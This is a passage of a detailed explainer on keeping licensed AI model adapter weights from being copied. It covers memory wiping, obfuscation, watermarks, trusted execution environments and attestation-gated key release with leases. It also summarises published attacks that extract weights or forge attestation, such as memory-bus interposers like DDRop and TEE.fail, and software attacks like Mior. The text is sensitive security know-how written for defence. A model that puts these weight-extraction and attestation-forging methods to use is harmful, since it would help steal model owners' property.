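A careful developer can reduce the number of readable copies and how long they last. The program can overwrite the master key as soon as it has unwrapped the data keys, and overwrite the weights when the session ends. Secure wiping is difficult because compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs, often remove these overwrites as unnecessary, according to RustCrypto's *Crate zeroize*. The library it documents prevents this. A program can also ask the operating system to keep certain memory out of the swap file.

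Wiping the decrypted weights from memory after use would have made some of the thefts in Sun and colleagues' study harder. Of the 15 models they list as taken from memory, 12 were still readable when the app was about to release that memory. Wiping protects against people who gain access later, such as a thief who steals a switched-off server or a technician who reads an old swap file. It does not stop an administrator from copying the weights while the model is running, and a licensee can install a loader that skips the wiping.

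Other products restrict which programs can read the decrypted weights. Thistle's *linux memory protection* describes a system for small devices that decrypts a model inside TrustZone, the TEE in many Arm processors. The system then places the decrypted weights in memory guarded by a module in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The module checks a program's signature before letting it read the weights. This can block other software on the device, including malware that has not taken over the kernel.

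A device owner who can replace the kernel can also remove the module, so the protection depends on whether the manufacturer has locked the device against such changes. Many phone makers lock their devices, but *TZ-LLM* (2025), a proposal for protecting language models on phones, warns that users can often get around these restrictions. A server that a hospital administers itself usually has no such lock.

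### Obfuscation and the cost of copying

Obfuscation makes software or data harder to understand without making it unusable. A developer might remove the names from a model's layers or turn the model into program code. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker can reuse a model without understanding it. This kind of obfuscation mainly stops people who search an app for files that look like models.

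More ambitious schemes disguise the weights themselves. A TEE on the device does the light calculations, while an ordinary GPU does the heavy ones with altered weights, and the TEE then corrects the results. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that several published schemes use combinations of four alterations: reordering a matrix's columns, rescaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a low-rank matrix.

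All four methods leave information about the original weights that an attacker can use. A column of weights is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. Reordering and rescaling the columns do not change these directions, and changing a few entries barely affects them. A low-rank matrix hides them only in a small part of the space. Since fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, the directions stay close to those in the public base model, so an attacker can compare the two.

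Zhou and colleagues combined this information with a little task data, typically less than 1% of the original training set, and built substitute models that performed about as well as the protected ones. Their own stronger scheme, which also mixes rows and columns, reduced the substitutes' average accuracy to what an attacker could reach without seeing any weights. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new scheme, and do not claim that it is secure in general. Owners of adapters built on public base models should be especially cautious, because every licensee already has the reference that the attack needs.

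Even imperfect obfuscation slows an attacker down. Whether the delay is enough depends on what the adapter is worth and how soon a better one will replace it. When Sun and colleagues warned companies about their exposed models, one replied that it expected malicious users to obtain some model data eventually, but not in a form of practical use. This is a reasonable aim for a cheap adapter that the owner updates every month.

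Decrypting at load is less reasonable for a valuable adapter with many customers. Sun and colleagues cite a price of $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a face-recognition licence that worked offline on any number of devices. At such prices, a dishonest customer could afford to hire an expert for several weeks to extract the weights. The attack also has to succeed only once, because everyone else can then use the copied weights.

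### Watermarks and contracts

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets an owner recognise a stolen model. Some watermarks are in the weights, and others appear in the model's answers to secret test questions. Zhu and colleagues call watermarking passive because it may help detect a theft but cannot prevent one.

*THEMIS* (2025), a watermarking system for phone apps, has the app store check for stolen models. The store keeps test inputs and the answers a watermarked model should give, then tries the inputs on suspicious apps. The test does not require access to the weights, so it can work even if the thief has encrypted the stolen model. An adapter owner could similarly test a rival's online service. The same test would not catch a hospital that kept using an expired adapter privately, because the owner could not send inputs to the hospital's model.

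Knowledge Space also describes a watermark specifically for adapters, called SEAL, which places a fixed secret matrix between B and A during training so that the finished adapter carries a trace of it. The owner needs access to the weights to verify this mark. If every customer receives the same mark, it may identify the owner but not the customer who leaked the adapter. To trace a leak to a customer, the owner has to give each one a differently marked version and record who received which.

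A contract can forbid copying, require the hospital to delete the adapter when the licence ends, and allow inspections. A contract works best against a known customer with money and a reputation to lose, in a country where the owner can sue. An employee who leaks the adapter anonymously has less to fear, and the contract doesn't bind an intruder. The signed licence helps prove what the hospital agreed to, and a watermark may help show where a public copy came from. To detect private use after the licence expires, the owner has to rely on inspections or an informant, since a hospital can report that it has deleted the adapter and still have a copy on a backup disk.

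## What trusted hardware protects and where it has failed

If the hospital's server decrypts the adapter inside a TEE, the administrators can still start, stop or delete the program that uses it, but they can't read the program's memory. The adapter's weights stay hidden even from the machine's owner, as long as the hardware works as its maker intended.

### How the hardware closes memory

The processor divides memory into small blocks called pages and records which program or virtual machine owns each one. It blocks software outside the TEE, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from accessing protected pages. It also turns off debugging inside the TEE.

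Access checks do not stop someone who attaches equipment to the memory modules, which are separate from the processor. The processor therefore encrypts protected data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. It generates the encryption keys itself, and no software can read them. Each processor also contains its own secret, which it uses to sign attestation reports.

### Enclaves, virtual machines and GPUs

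TEEs differ in how much they enclose, and so in how much software the adapter's owner has to trust:

| Type | Examples | What is inside | What the owner has to trust besides the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program enclave | Intel SGX | Part of one program | That part of the program |
| Confidential virtual machine | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The program, its libraries and the machine's operating system |
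| Confidential GPU | Nvidia H100 and later | The GPU's memory and calculations | Nvidia's firmware, and usually a confidential virtual machine beside the GPU |

A program enclave has the least code to check, but developers have to write software specially for it. The first version of SGX, for personal computers, supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, which is ample for a 35-megabyte adapter but too little for most base models. Intel raised the limit to a terabyte on servers, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that this meant giving up integrity checks and protection against replayed data. Intel has discontinued SGX for personal computers and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, will phase out the server version in favour of TDX after the Diamond Rapids processor generation. New licensing systems are therefore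 more likely to use confidential virtual machines, which run existing software with few changes.

Language models usually run on GPUs, which have their own memory. Nvidia's H100 needs a TEE on the main processor, and the two encrypt all data sent over PCIe, the connection between them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or NVLink, the fast link between GPUs, but the newer B100 encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) states that Intel TDX and Nvidia's current protections together keep weights encrypted at every stage, from the main processor to the links between GPUs.

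Outsiders have trouble verifying such descriptions. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) call Nvidia's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. They had to reconstruct its design before they could test it, and they reported their security findings to Nvidia.

### Two designs for protected inference

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running AI models in TEEs, describes two ways to include an accelerator, such as a GPU, in a protected system. In one, the accelerator has its own TEE, decrypts the weights in its private memory, and encrypts its results before sending them out. The owner can give the key directly to the accelerator, so that the main processor only passes on data it can't decrypt. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator,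 as with the H100.

The other design attaches an accelerator without a TEE to an enclave on the main processor. Hardware rules may allow only the enclave to use the accelerator, or the enclave may be a whole virtual machine that includes the accelerator. This works with ordinary GPUs, but the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the design "is not airtight". It is a poor choice for a server in the hospital's building, where staff could tap the connection.

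In both designs, the enclave program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets. It fetches the encrypted weights and the key after it starts. Many adapter owners could therefore share one loader and split the cost of having experts review it.

### Decrypting on the way to the accelerator

In phones and other small devices, the main processor and the AI accelerator often share the same memory chips, so an administrator may be able to read the weights while the accelerator uses them. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) recovered every weight of three small models this way on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. The attack required ordinary administrator privileges but no software flaw.

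The Tessera design keeps the weights encrypted in shared memory. A hardware unit between the memory and the accelerator decrypts them 64 bytes at a time and puts them in the accelerator's on-chip memory, which the main processor cannot read. The hardware erases this memory before another program can use the accelerator.

The unit uses AES in counter mode. It encrypts a counter to make a stream of random-looking bytes, the keystream, and combines it with the encrypted weights (⊕ means that two bits give 1 if they differ and 0 if they match):

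weights = ciphertext ⊕ keystream

The counter depends on the memory address, not the data, so the unit can compute the keystream while it waits for the memory to respond. On the newer Jetson AGX Orin, the AES calculation took 12.1 nanoseconds and the memory took 38.7 to respond. Naskar projects that Tessera would reach 98.4% of the maximum memory speed on a computer with DDR5, the current generation of server and PC memory. The projection is based on existing processors because nobody has yet built the chip.

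Tessera also ties a model to one device and one app. The developer uses the device's public key to encrypt the model's key together with a hash of the app's signing certificate. Only that device can recover the model's key, and it will use the key only for that app. The encrypted package has no expiry date, so a time-limited licence would need an additional mechanism.

The most serious gap is that Tessera does not detect tampering. In counter mode, changing one bit of the ciphertext changes the same bit of the decrypted weight. Someone who can write to the memory could therefore make a radiology model misread certain scans without the hardware detecting it. Naskar suggests adding authentication and considers this the most urgent step before production.

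### Attestation

A key broker on the other side of the internet can't see what kind of machine is asking for a key. Attestation gives it evidence in three steps:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware or its trusted firmware computes the measurement of the software loaded into it.
2. The enclave creates a new key pair and requests a report. The report contains the measurement, the firmware version, whether debugging is on, and the new public key. The chip's attestation system signs it.
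3. The broker follows a chain of certificates from the signature to the chip maker's root certificate. It then compares the contents of the report with what the adapter's owner accepts.

The public key in the report allows the broker to encrypt its reply so that only this enclave can read it.

Attestation also helps enforce the base-model term in the hospital's licence. If the report shows that the approved loader is running, the broker can rely on the loader's hash of the base model.

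A matching measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. A loader that writes decrypted weights to a log file also has a valid measurement. Somebody has to read the code before approving it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the source code available to every party. The parties also need to know that the running program came from that source. A reproducible build lets them check this, because anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file and therefore the same measurement.

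An approved loader can become unsafe when somebody discovers a flaw in it. If the owner leaves the old version's measurement on the approved list, an attacker can run that version and exploit the flaw to take the weights. The broker also has to reject enclaves with debugging turned on, since their operator can inspect them as they run.

An attestation report also doesn't normally show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can present evidence from a genuine machine while diverting the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affects products including Meta's Private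 Processing system for WhatsApp. A broker that relied on the same protocol might send an adapter's key to the compromised machine.

Attestation also depends on the signature method. Intel's reports use signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a kind whose security came into doubt in December 2026. If those doubts prove justified, a forger could produce false reports without attacking the hardware.

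### Attacks on the memory connection

Researchers published three physical attacks on server TEEs in autumn 2025 and a fourth in September 2026. All four use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Hardware | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with older DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys |
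| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Changed protected memory, and forged attestation on TDX |

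These prices matter because many people had assumed that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. They built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted data passing between the processor and memory. Current server processors encrypt this data deterministically, so the same value at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. If a program handles a small set of known values while it signs something, the observer can work out which ones it used and reconstruct the signing key. In TEE.fail, the Intel machines had the latest updates and Intel's attestation service rated them as fully trusted. AMD's newest processors have an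 option that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from somebody who taps the wires.

Battering RAM and DDRop both attack memory. Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same location. KU Leuven, where some of its authors work, says it bypassed the fixes Intel and AMD made after an earlier attack. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) makes memory modules silently discard new data. Server TEEs do not check that data is up to date, so the processor reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly.

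DDRop's attack on attestation is particularly useful to a dishonest licensee. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software they like, then replaces its measurement with that of an approved one. The hospital could run a loader that saves the decrypted weights while the broker receives valid evidence for the owner's loader. TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks that prevents DDRop from tampering with other people's virtual machines, but attackers can still forge the measurement of their own.

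### What the chip makers say

Intel and AMD do not consider physical attacks to be faults they have to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says such attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel (2025) took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, saying that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or replay. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends this position to the company's DDR5 servers. Intel does recommend the stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, and advises anyone relying on a machine to check how well it is physically protected.

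The companies can fairly say that they never promised more, and Intel described these limits in 2021. But the person who runs the machine can usually open the case, and customers often buy a TEE so that they do not have to trust that person.

A fix is unlikely soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with every write, and that Intel dropped it partly because it was slow. The paper concludes that waiting for better hardware is not realistic as of 2026.

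### Attacks from software

The makers do issue fixes for flaws that let software through the barrier. Two attacks on AMD SEV-SNP became public in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) interferes with the processor as it starts up, leaving the table that records who owns each memory page partly uninitialized. The host can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or make a malicious machine's attestation report show the measurement of a harmless one.

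The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts to read and write the memory. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the computer, as well as a device such as a graphics card. An outside hacker would struggle to get all three, but a hospital with its own server already has them. The researchers tested only one processor, from AMD's latest server generation. AMD planned to give server makers the full firmware update in December.

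The other attack, Skyfall, recovers data that the processor leaves behind when a virtual machine fails to start. The attacker needs to control only the hypervisor. The researchers extracted a disk-encryption key from a test machine that they had altered to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could achieve the same timing from outside. The key to a sealed adapter would be an equally good target.

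Updates help the adapter's owner only if the broker can tell which machines have installed them. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a broker can refuse a machine that is out of date. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that this check can fail too. The paper describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation, derive their attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker could sign a report that falsely claims the latest firmware.

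### Side channels

A side channel reveals information indirectly, through a program's behaviour, such as its timing or the parts of memory it uses. Attackers learn most by single-stepping, which means running a program one instruction at a time and observing each step. Intel built a defence against single-stepping into TDX. In *TDXdown*, Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth got around this defence by slowing the processor down. heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions* reported that Intel fixed this flaw in version 1.5.06 of the TDX software and left a second for application developers to address.

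*TDXploit*, presented in 2025, defeated the improved defence by predicting and manipulating its behaviour. It stepped through programs with more than 99.99% accuracy, which was better than attackers could do with no defence. The researchers tested the method on a common digital signature program.

Later work targeted language models directly. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) reconstructed users' prompts to Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 inside TDX virtual machines by watching which parts of memory the tokenizer used. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and looks up each one in a table. It runs on the main processor before the GPU receives anything, so a confidential GPU gives no protection. The attack needs only software on the host, and it worked on all three generations of Intel processor the researchers tried.

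These attacks threaten the hospital's patients more than they threaten the adapter's weights. A model normally reads all of an adapter's weights in the same order, whatever their values, so the pattern of memory use mainly reveals the adapter's shape, which is already public in the header of a CryptoTensors file. The decryption key is more exposed than the weights. Hornetz and colleagues also recovered an AES key from a program that used lookup tables, so a loader should use the processor's built-in AES instructions, which don't need them.

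The people who write the enclave's software are largely responsible for preventing side-channel leaks. Intel excludes these leaks from the protections it claims for TDX, and AMD's *TDXRay*, its response to the attack on prompts, describes the techniques as already known and out of scope for SEV-SNP.

### Why a stolen attestation key does more damage

An attacker who steals an attestation key can sign a report for an enclave that does not exist. The report can name any approved loader, so a broker that checks only the report will send the decryption key to an ordinary computer. The attacker can repeat this with every adapter whose broker trusts that type of chip, whereas copying a radiology adapter gives them only that one. Chuang and colleagues point out that the forged reports work from any processor, so the attacker no longer needs the machine that the key came from.

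GPUs are also affected. Chuang and colleagues presented genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine, and passed Nvidia's checks while running AI programs without any TEE. This worked because the system relied on the main processor's TEE to prove that the GPU belonged to the same protected machine, and the researchers could forge that proof.

The attacker still needs a licence for each adapter, or somebody else's identity. The chip maker can also withdraw its certificate for a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft. A forged report has a valid signature, so the broker has no obvious reason to suspect it.

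### Who owns the machine

In a cloud company's data centre, a physical attacker has to get past locks, cameras and other staff. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the people who might gain physical access: technicians and contractors, anyone who handles the hardware before delivery, and governments that can compel access. The DDRop attack requires only one short visit, after which the attacker works entirely in software.

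A hospital that owns its server already has physical access to it. The hospital also controls the BIOS and the hypervisor, and can take as long as it likes over an attack. At the prices Sun and colleagues cite, a one-year offline face-recognition licence costs more than 300 times as much as the parts for DDRop. The skill to use those parts is harder to find, but DDRop's circuit designs and firmware are public.

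Trusted hardware protects an adapter best when the licensee rents a machine from a reputable cloud company. The licensee then controls neither the hypervisor nor the building, and the TEE prevents the company's administrators from simply reading the weights. The adapter's owner still has to trust the company to keep its staff from tampering with the hardware and to install updates promptly.

The owner also needs evidence that the machine is where it is claimed to be. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which the broker sends keys only to individually listed processors. This makes stolen attestation keys much less useful, because one taken from an unlisted machine can't be used to obtain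 the broker's keys.

A list gives much less protection to a server in the hospital's basement. The broker can use it to identify the processor making a request, but the hospital still has that processor and can attach an interposer to it. The hospital could instead put its server in a data centre run by an independent company, which would control physical access. If the server has to stay in the hospital, a TEE still stops an administrator from copying the weights with ordinary tools, so a thief would need to carry out a deliberate and technically demanding attack. This may be enough for a moderately priced adapter and a customer who would lose a great deal from being caught, but it is not enough for an adapter whose theft would be a disaster. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND, a US research institute, calls for TEEs with physical protection in its two highest security levels for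 model weights, and Intel and AMD exclude physical protection from their server products.

The weakest arrangement is to send keys to any machine with a valid report, because the adapter owner must then trust strangers not to tamper with their own computers. Some blockchain networks work this way, and Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of several blockchain systems, including one that shared a single master key among all its participants.

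Chips that resist physical attack do exist for embedded equipment. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which combine AI processing with other functions, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. They are not server processors, but an adapter for a small model inside a medical scanner might not need one.

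## How a key is released, renewed and withdrawn

Even when an owner trusts a customer's hardware, the key broker still has to get the decryption key into the right enclave and stop that enclave from using the adapter once the licence ends.

### The release protocol

Suppose the hospital's server has a confidential virtual machine and a confidential GPU, and the sealed radiology adapter is already on its disk. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of the company's guidance on running private models on customers' machines, begins with some preparation. The model's owner builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model and writes the release policy. The machine's operator sets up the firmware and the GPU, then launches the virtual machine from that image. With the licence checks added, the exchange with the broker goes as follows:

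1. The loader in the enclave creates a new key pair and asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
2. The loader obtains an attestation report that contains the challenge and the new public key. It also obtains a report from the GPU with the same challenge.
3. It sends both reports to the broker, along with the licence certificate and a signature made with the hospital's private key.
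4. The broker checks the licence.
5. The broker checks the reports against the chip makers' certificates and the owner's policy.
6. If everything is in order, the broker encrypts the adapter's master key to the public key in the report and sends the result.
7. The loader recovers the master key inside the enclave, unwraps the data keys and decrypts the adapter.

The basic sequence for releasing a key predates most language models. Gramine's *PyTorch PPML Framework Tutorial* gives a working example for Intel SGX in which a user encrypts an image classifier, verifies the remote enclave and then sends the key to the enclave. The Python script that runs the classifier needs no changes.

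Each of the broker's checks stops a different attack:

| What the broker checks | What this stops |
|---|---|
| The owner's signature on the licence, the licensee's identity, the dates and the list of revoked licences | Requests from strangers and former customers |
| The challenge in the report matches the one just issued | Replay of a report that the hospital recorded before it changed the machine |
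| The report contains the public key that will receive the adapter key | Relay of a genuine report from a different enclave |
| The chip's certificate leads back to the chip maker | An imitation enclave in ordinary software |
| The chip maker has not withdrawn that certificate | Reports forged with a key that the maker knows to be stolen |
| The firmware is recent enough | Attacks that a later update fixed |
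| The measurement is on the approved list and debugging is off | A loader that saves the decrypted weights, or an operator who inspects its memory |
| The GPU is in confidential mode | Copying the weights from ordinary GPU memory |

The broker has to withhold the key whenever it can't complete a check. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists tests for this that use a harmless sample key. The broker should release the sample key to an approved machine, but withhold it if someone changes the disk image or the number of virtual processors, turns off the GPU's confidential mode, or lets the verification certificates expire. The owner and the hospital could run these tests together before the broker handles the real key.

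### Binding the key to one enclave

In a relay attack, the hospital runs the approved loader in a genuine enclave and a modified loader on an ordinary computer. The modified loader requests the key, passes the broker's challenge to the enclave, and forwards the enclave's valid report to the broker. The challenge is fresh and the measurement is correct, so a broker that checked nothing else would send the key to the ordinary computer.

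Channel binding prevents this by including the recipient's public key in the report. The approved loader reports only its own public key, and the matching private key never leaves the enclave. An Intel TDX report has room for 64 bytes of data chosen by the enclave, and Li and colleagues fill it with a single hash:

d = SHA-512(p, n, K, s, ρ, w, H(L))

Here p is the protocol version, n is the 32-byte challenge, K is the public key of the enclave's TLS connection, and s is the session identifier. The input ρ records whether the other party is a client or the adapter's owner, w identifies the workload, and H(L) is a hash of the log of what the machine loaded as it started. The party receiving the report recomputes d from the values it expects and refuses to continue if the result differs, so a report made for one session cannot be used in another.

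Li and colleagues send the adapter key through the TLS connection that the attestation report identifies. It is safer to also encrypt the key to a public key in that report. Researchers in Dresden found that attackers could divert some attested connections to a compromised machine, but that machine could not decrypt a key encrypted this way. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for testing models without revealing them, uses this kind of encryption to deliver models to an enclave.

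GPU reports need similar care because a genuine report can come from a GPU in another computer. Intel considers checking the processor and GPU together more secure than checking the GPU alone. Putting the same challenge in both reports shows that both are recent, but not that the two chips are connected. The approved software in the enclave has to set up the encrypted link to the GPU and confirm that the same GPU produced the report.

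### Identifying the program that asks

A launch measurement covers the software that a virtual machine starts with, but a server often starts more programs later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's version of Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs in packages called containers across many servers. In the company's main arrangement, each server is one confidential virtual machine, so two containers on it have the same attestation even if they hold different programs. A broker that relied on the launch measurement alone would give the adapter's key to either container.

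*C8s*, the company's paper on the system (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), sets three conditions for releasing a key. The virtual machine must have an approved measurement and recent firmware, the container must match a signed list, and the key's policy must allow that combination of virtual machine and container. According to Confidential AI, the right container started with the wrong options can obtain the encrypted weights but not the key. This rule is sensible because a harmless program may have a debugging option that writes its memory to disk. Gramine's tutorial lets the host choose startup options for convenience, but warns developers not to allow this in production.

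Alternatively, each group of containers can run in its own confidential virtual machine, as in Nvidia's guidance for Kubernetes. Asad and colleagues also support this arrangement. It separates customers more strictly, but each virtual machine typically needs a few hundred extra megabytes of memory, and groups can't share a GPU while they run.

Strict measurements also make updates harder. According to Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling*, if an emergency repair changes a measured component, the broker stops releasing keys until somebody reviews and registers the new measurement. A hospital that installed a security update on Friday and restarted its server might be unable to use its radiology adapter until Monday. The adapter's owner can avoid this by approving the new version before the hospital installs it and withdrawing approval of the old one afterwards.

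### Who can reach the key

A broker may handle the keys to many adapters, so an attacker who takes control of it could get those keys without attacking any customer's hardware. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not address.

Asad and colleagues reduce this risk by running the broker itself in an enclave and giving it as little access to keys as possible. In their recommended mode, the owner runs a separate service that stores the adapter's key. The broker checks each request and forwards it with the attestation report. The owner's service then independently verifies the report and encrypts the key to the requesting enclave. The broker passes on the encrypted key but can't read it, and the owner can refuse any request.

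This mode requires a service that can encrypt a key to whatever public key the enclave presents, which many cloud key-management products can't do. If an owner uses one of those products, the broker can fetch the unencrypted key and pass it on. An attacker who compromised the broker could then read every key that passed through during the attack, but not those from earlier requests.

Nvidia's guidance for virtual machines puts the service that stores the key on the customer's premises. If the hospital administers that service and can change its policy, it can approve its own requests for the key, so the attestation checks no longer restrain it. An independent company could administer the service instead, or the owner could run it remotely.

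Nvidia recommends logging every release decision, with the machine's identity, the software version, the time and the reason for any refusal. An owner could use this log to notice, for example, that one hospital's licence was in use on five servers.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed open standard that combines many of these checks. It consists of a preview specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that "WCM protects the model from the customer", whereas existing confidential AI does the reverse. The standard is for model weights in general, and an adapter is a file of weights, so its owner could presumably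 give it a manifest too.

Siddique explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the accepted measurements of the serving software and the required hardware evidence. If the policy requires a GPU, the broker must check evidence from both the GPU and the processor. Key release follows the protocol described above, with a single-use challenge and a key encrypted to the requesting enclave.

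The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who operates the key broker, both sign the policy. Neither can change the terms without invalidating the other's signature. The broker also records in advance which manifest they agreed on, so a customer can't substitute a more generous one signed with new keys.

Even with the joint signature, a hospital that acted as its own custodian, on a server it fully controlled, could ignore the manifest and take the key. The owner therefore needs a custodian who is independent of the customer, or a broker in an enclave that the custodian can't alter.

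WCM also covers the lineage of derived models (which model each one came from). If the hospital merges the radiology adapter into its base model, or quantizes the weights (stores them at lower precision to save memory), the resulting file has a different hash. The original manifest no longer identifies it, although it contains the same skill. A rule for derived models has to link the new file to the old one and carry over the restrictions.

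An enclave can supply evidence for that connection. In *Attestable Audits*, an enclave quantizes a model and hashes both the original and the result. An attestation with both hashes could show that the result came from the original. A model trained on the adapter's answers would be much harder to trace, because that training can happen on any computer.

Siddique's public example shows how the broker applies the measurement rule. The program creates a manifest, signs it with both parties' keys and registers it with the broker. It then requests a key twice, each time with a fresh challenge. The broker releases a key for the first request, which contains the approved measurement, and refuses the second because its measurement is not on the accepted list. The broker and the supposed enclave run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation and a placeholder key. The example loads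 no weights, and it does not encrypt the key to an enclave as a real release would.

The test suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, covering manifest signatures, key release, the duties of the running enclave, and derived models. OPAQUE's own software passes all of them, which Siddique calls a self-test rather than independent certification. The tests are useful for checking whether a second developer has implemented the same rules. However, they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence, so an owner has to test the actual hardware separately.

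According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, as a reproducible build should. The hardware runs are evidence that the protocol works in practice, but OPAQUE did them itself and did not test whether the protocol resists a hostile owner of the machine. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a hardware test of WCM.

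Pogorelec also notes that WCM can't detect a report signed with a stolen attestation key. OPAQUE acknowledges the published attacks and does not claim to have solved this problem.

### Leases and renewal

Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup. In the company's acceptance tests, disabling a model's key takes effect when the service next starts. Until then, the hospital's server could keep using the adapter, as it could with decrypt-at-load.

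A lease limits this by giving the enclave permission for only a short period. WCM requires the enclave to renew its lease at a set interval. If the lease lapses, the enclave must stop serving and wipe the key. The loader performs these steps. If a licensee removed these steps from the loader, its measurement would change and the broker would refuse the key.

To stop properly, the loader has to erase every readable copy of the keys and the adapter, including any merged model. Siddique warns that changing a status value in a Python program does not prove that the program has erased anything from memory. Reviewers therefore need to examine the code that erases these copies as closely as the code that receives the key.

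Asad and colleagues use short-lived certificates in a similar way. Each enclave needs a certificate to communicate with the others and must repeat its attestation to get a new one. The broker refuses if the firmware is now too old or the software is no longer approved. A running machine's launch measurement doesn't change, so repeated attestation mainly lets the broker apply rules that have changed since the machine started.

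Asad and colleagues see an advantage in having no separate revocation channel that could fail. An adapter's owner would still want the loader to wipe its memory, because an expired certificate stops communication but doesn't erase the weights.

### A licence revoked at hour three

Suppose the hospital receives a 24-hour lease at hour zero and its enclave tries to renew every six hours. The owner revokes the licence at hour three. What happens next depends on whether the broker can only decline the renewal or can also send a stop order:

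| Time | Broker only declines renewal | Broker also sends a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The enclave receives the key and a lease until hour 24 | The same |
| Hour 3 | The owner revokes the licence, but the adapter keeps running | The enclave verifies the order, stops serving, wipes its memory and sends confirmation |
| Hour 6 | The broker refuses to renew, and the adapter runs on under the first lease | The adapter is no longer available |
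| Hour 24 | The lease lapses, and the enclave stops and wipes its memory | No change |
| Use after revocation | 21 hours | Seconds, if the order arrives |

*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stop order that makes the enclave erase the adapter and return a final attestation with a revocation marker.

However, the hospital controls its own network and can block the stop order. If it disconnects the server at hour two, the enclave keeps running until hour 24 in both columns. The hospital doesn't need to know when the owner will revoke the licence, because it can keep the server disconnected and reconnect for a few seconds each time the enclave has to renew. A stop order therefore doesn't change the longest possible use after revocation, which is the time left on the lease.

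A stop order is still useful when the customer cooperates. If the owner discovers that the adapter misses a certain kind of fracture, the hospital will want to stop using it at once. If no confirmation arrives, the owner also learns that the adapter may still be running, though a blocked message looks much like an ordinary network fault.

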